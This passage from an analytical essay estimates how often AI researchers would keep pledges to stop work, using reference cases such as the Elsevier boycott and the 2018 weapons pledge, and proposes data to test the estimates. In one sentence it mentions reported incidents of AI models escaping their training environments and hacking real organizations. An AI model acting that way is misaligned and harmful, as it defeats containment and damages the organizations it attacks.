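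The results for stopping work are very different. Of the 300 signers whose employer skips a review, 120 stop work and 180 continue. The other 700 never face the choice. Counting only breaches would suggest that 820 of the 1,000 signers, or 82%, kept their word, but only 40% of those who faced the choice stopped work. The pledge caused 12 of the 120 to stop (4% of 300), and the other 108 would have stopped anyway.

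The 40% estimate could easily be wrong. Among boycotters who had published, 62% avoided Elsevier for four years, and if breaches continued at the same pace, 55% would avoid it for five. Refusing to work on a company's main product is harder than choosing another journal, so 40% seems more realistic than 55%. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference case.

| Reference case | Share who stop work when tested (%) | People who stop work (of 300) | Signers with no breach (of 1,000) |
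|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on request | 14 | 42 | 742 |
| Giving pledge after five years | 29 | 87 | 787 |
| Forecast above | 40 | 120 | 820 |
| Elsevier boycott, extended to five years | 55 | 165 | 865 |

The data-sharing figure is probably too pessimistic for a voluntary pledge, and none of these cases can improve the estimate of the pledge's effect. Rosenbaum's results are consistent with anything from no effect to an effect of about 11 percentage points, or 33 people. Donors guessed that a third of their own giving was due to their pledge. If the same share of those who stopped did so because of the pledge, that would be 40 people.

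The share of signers who face the choice makes an even bigger difference to the public record. Suppose there are 1,000 signers, and 40% of those who face the choice keep the pledge. If only 5% face it, 970 signers will have no breach on record. If 80% face it, only 520 will, even though the signers are just as reliable.

A pledge that changes what 12 people do may still be important. Turner believed that ten researchers whom Google couldn't easily replace would have more influence than 100 ordinary engineers. However, people with that much influence may also be the ones who would act without a pledge. Some researchers apparently didn't need one. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI risk, and several researchers at other companies had done something similar in recent years, according to Fortune (2026).

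### Where the comparison with other pledges fails

The forecast treats signers' decisions as independent, as donors' decisions mostly are. But AI researchers work for a handful of companies, so a single contract or product launch can test hundreds of them in the same week. They will also watch what their colleagues do. Many might follow if a few respected people leave, but leaving will look pointless if nobody else does. An average of 40% could therefore combine outcomes close to zero at one company and close to 100% at another.

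When a pledge has few signers, a handful of people can also change the result. The protein-design commitments have fewer than 200 signers, and a count of senior signers at one AI company might include only five or ten. In a group that small, classifying Dean differently could move the follow-through rate by 10 or 20 points.

It isn't clear whether close professional networks make researchers more or less likely to keep their pledges. Colleagues are a better-informed audience than the readers of a gym noticeboard, and a researcher who breaks a promise may meet the same people at conferences for decades. But in the oath experiments, people who were also committed to somebody else responded less to an oath. A researcher may feel a similar commitment to her team if keeping her pledge would leave them to finish the model without her.

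A pledge can also go out of date. In 2018, it was natural to imagine someone building a weapon that chose its own targets. By 2026, the practical question was whether to keep improving a general-purpose model that a military customer might connect to such a weapon. Researchers who refuse to work may also become easier to replace as AI systems do more of the research. A commenter on the walk-out proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the proposal's author agreed that the window for a walk-out to have a major impact may be closing.

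Finally, a researcher may have to keep a promise to stop work only once. Missed payments can show that a donor's commitment is weakening, but a one-time promise gives no similar warning before the event it was supposed to prevent.

### Whether a pledge can matter without changing its signers

People who organize pledges could accept all of this and still think pledges are worthwhile. Even if a pledge doesn't change any signer's behavior, it might inform policymakers, help colleagues coordinate, or give critics something to cite later.

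Some evidence suggests that signatures inform policymakers, but it comes from letters rather than pledges. A week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and cited its more than 1,300 signers in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But he also cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organizations, which might have been enough to persuade him. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) included a call from state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier". They too were reacting to alarming behavior by AI models, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that the letter influenced them.

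Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes forecasts about AI, revised his probabilities and became more optimistic largely because of the letter, thezvi reported. This was reasonable even if signing changed nobody's behavior, because the signatures showed how many people inside the companies were worried.

The walk-out proposal goes beyond a letter on the grounds that a promise to make a sacrifice shows stronger concern than an opinion does. That is plausible, but only if people believe the signers. If an employer expects 40% of signers to act, 1,000 signatures should worry it about as much as 400 certain departures. Turner warns that if signers don't act, everyone will take the next promise less seriously.

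Turner also describes a case in which signatures seem to have affected the Pentagon. He quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that Pentagon officials had become more wary of relying on Google, partly because some of its researchers had signed the brief supporting Anthropic. News of Google's contract came less than six weeks later, so the signatures could at most have delayed it.

Coordination is the strongest reason to have a pledge rather than a letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all be better off slowing down but each fear being the only one to do it. Like a lone boycotter of Elsevier, a researcher who stops work alone achieves little and may lose her job. Under a conditional pledge, she has to act only if enough others have promised to do the same.

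A conditional pledge still depends on people keeping their word once the condition is met. If the organizers want 500 researchers to stop work and expect 40% of signers to follow through, they need 1,250 signatures. Even that might not be enough if some signers wait for others to stop first.

The proposal would also publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. This would protect signers from their employers, but it would also remove the audience that might hold them to the promise. Many researchers may want that protection. According to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day did so anonymously, even though they were only making a request.

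The protein designers did more together after their pledge. In January 2025, members of the same research community answered a U.S. government request for information on the safety of biological AI models (Rosetta Commons, 2025). That month, experts also met to draw up *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a set of recommended actions that builds on the 2024 commitments. But the commitments came out of a summit in October 2023, so these scientists were already organized before anyone signed. This again looks like selection, at the level of a group rather than a person.

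It is clearer that pledges make later criticism possible. In February 2026, Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasted this with Musk's signature on the 2018 pledge and quoted a 2017 letter in which Musk and others asked the United Nations to ban such weapons. Critics could have accused Musk of inconsistency from the letter alone, but they needed the pledge to ask whether he had broken his word. Whether entering the contest did so depends on details such as whether a person approves each attack.

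It is much less clear that such criticism changes behavior. Google withdrew from a similar drone contest that same month after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, although it officially cited a lack of resources. No public evidence suggests that the pledge played a part. Dean left Google several weeks after Turner's essay appeared, but the timing doesn't prove that the essay was the reason.

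### Data that would test the predictions

The quickest test would use the weapons pledge, which has thousands of signers and eight years of later behavior to study. Researchers could look up signers' employers, patents and publications, as Heyman and colleagues did for the Elsevier boycott, and compare them with those of people who published at the same AI conferences before 2018 but didn't sign. A second test could use Google's contract. If signers at Google left at a higher rate over the following year than non-signers of similar rank and views, the pledge may have influenced them.

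| Prediction | Data to collect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signers were already inclined to act | Views and job choices before signing | Signers resembled their colleagues beforehand but behaved differently afterward |
| Regular promises lapse early and quietly | Yearly checks on every signer, including those who don't reply | Losses are small at first, or most people who stop say so publicly |
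| Signers reinterpret the text | What each signer thinks would break the pledge, recorded at signing and again later | Their answers stay the same after a tempting offer |
| Specific acts hold better | DNA purchase records and independent reviews of protein designers' research | Signers keep the general promise as often as the DNA rule |
| New jobs and large stakes test a pledge hardest | Job changes and stock holdings | Breaches are no more common after a move or a large stock award |

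Some of these data would be hard to get. Few researchers will disclose how much stock they own, and it is too late to ask the 2018 signers what they thought "support" meant when they signed.

It may not be possible to measure the pledge effect directly. A comparison of 300 signers who had to choose between a pledge and a job with 300 matched non-signers would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, twice the forecast effect of 4 points. Detecting a 4-point effect reliably would take around 2,400 people in each group, and there may never be that many AI researchers who have faced that choice.

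An organizer could still randomize details, such as which signers receive a yearly reminder or which of two wordings they see. It would also help to ask signers, when they sign, whether the pledge would require them to resign if their employer sold a general-purpose model to a military with no binding limits on its use. If the 2018 signers had answered that question, it would be much easier to tell which of them had kept their word.
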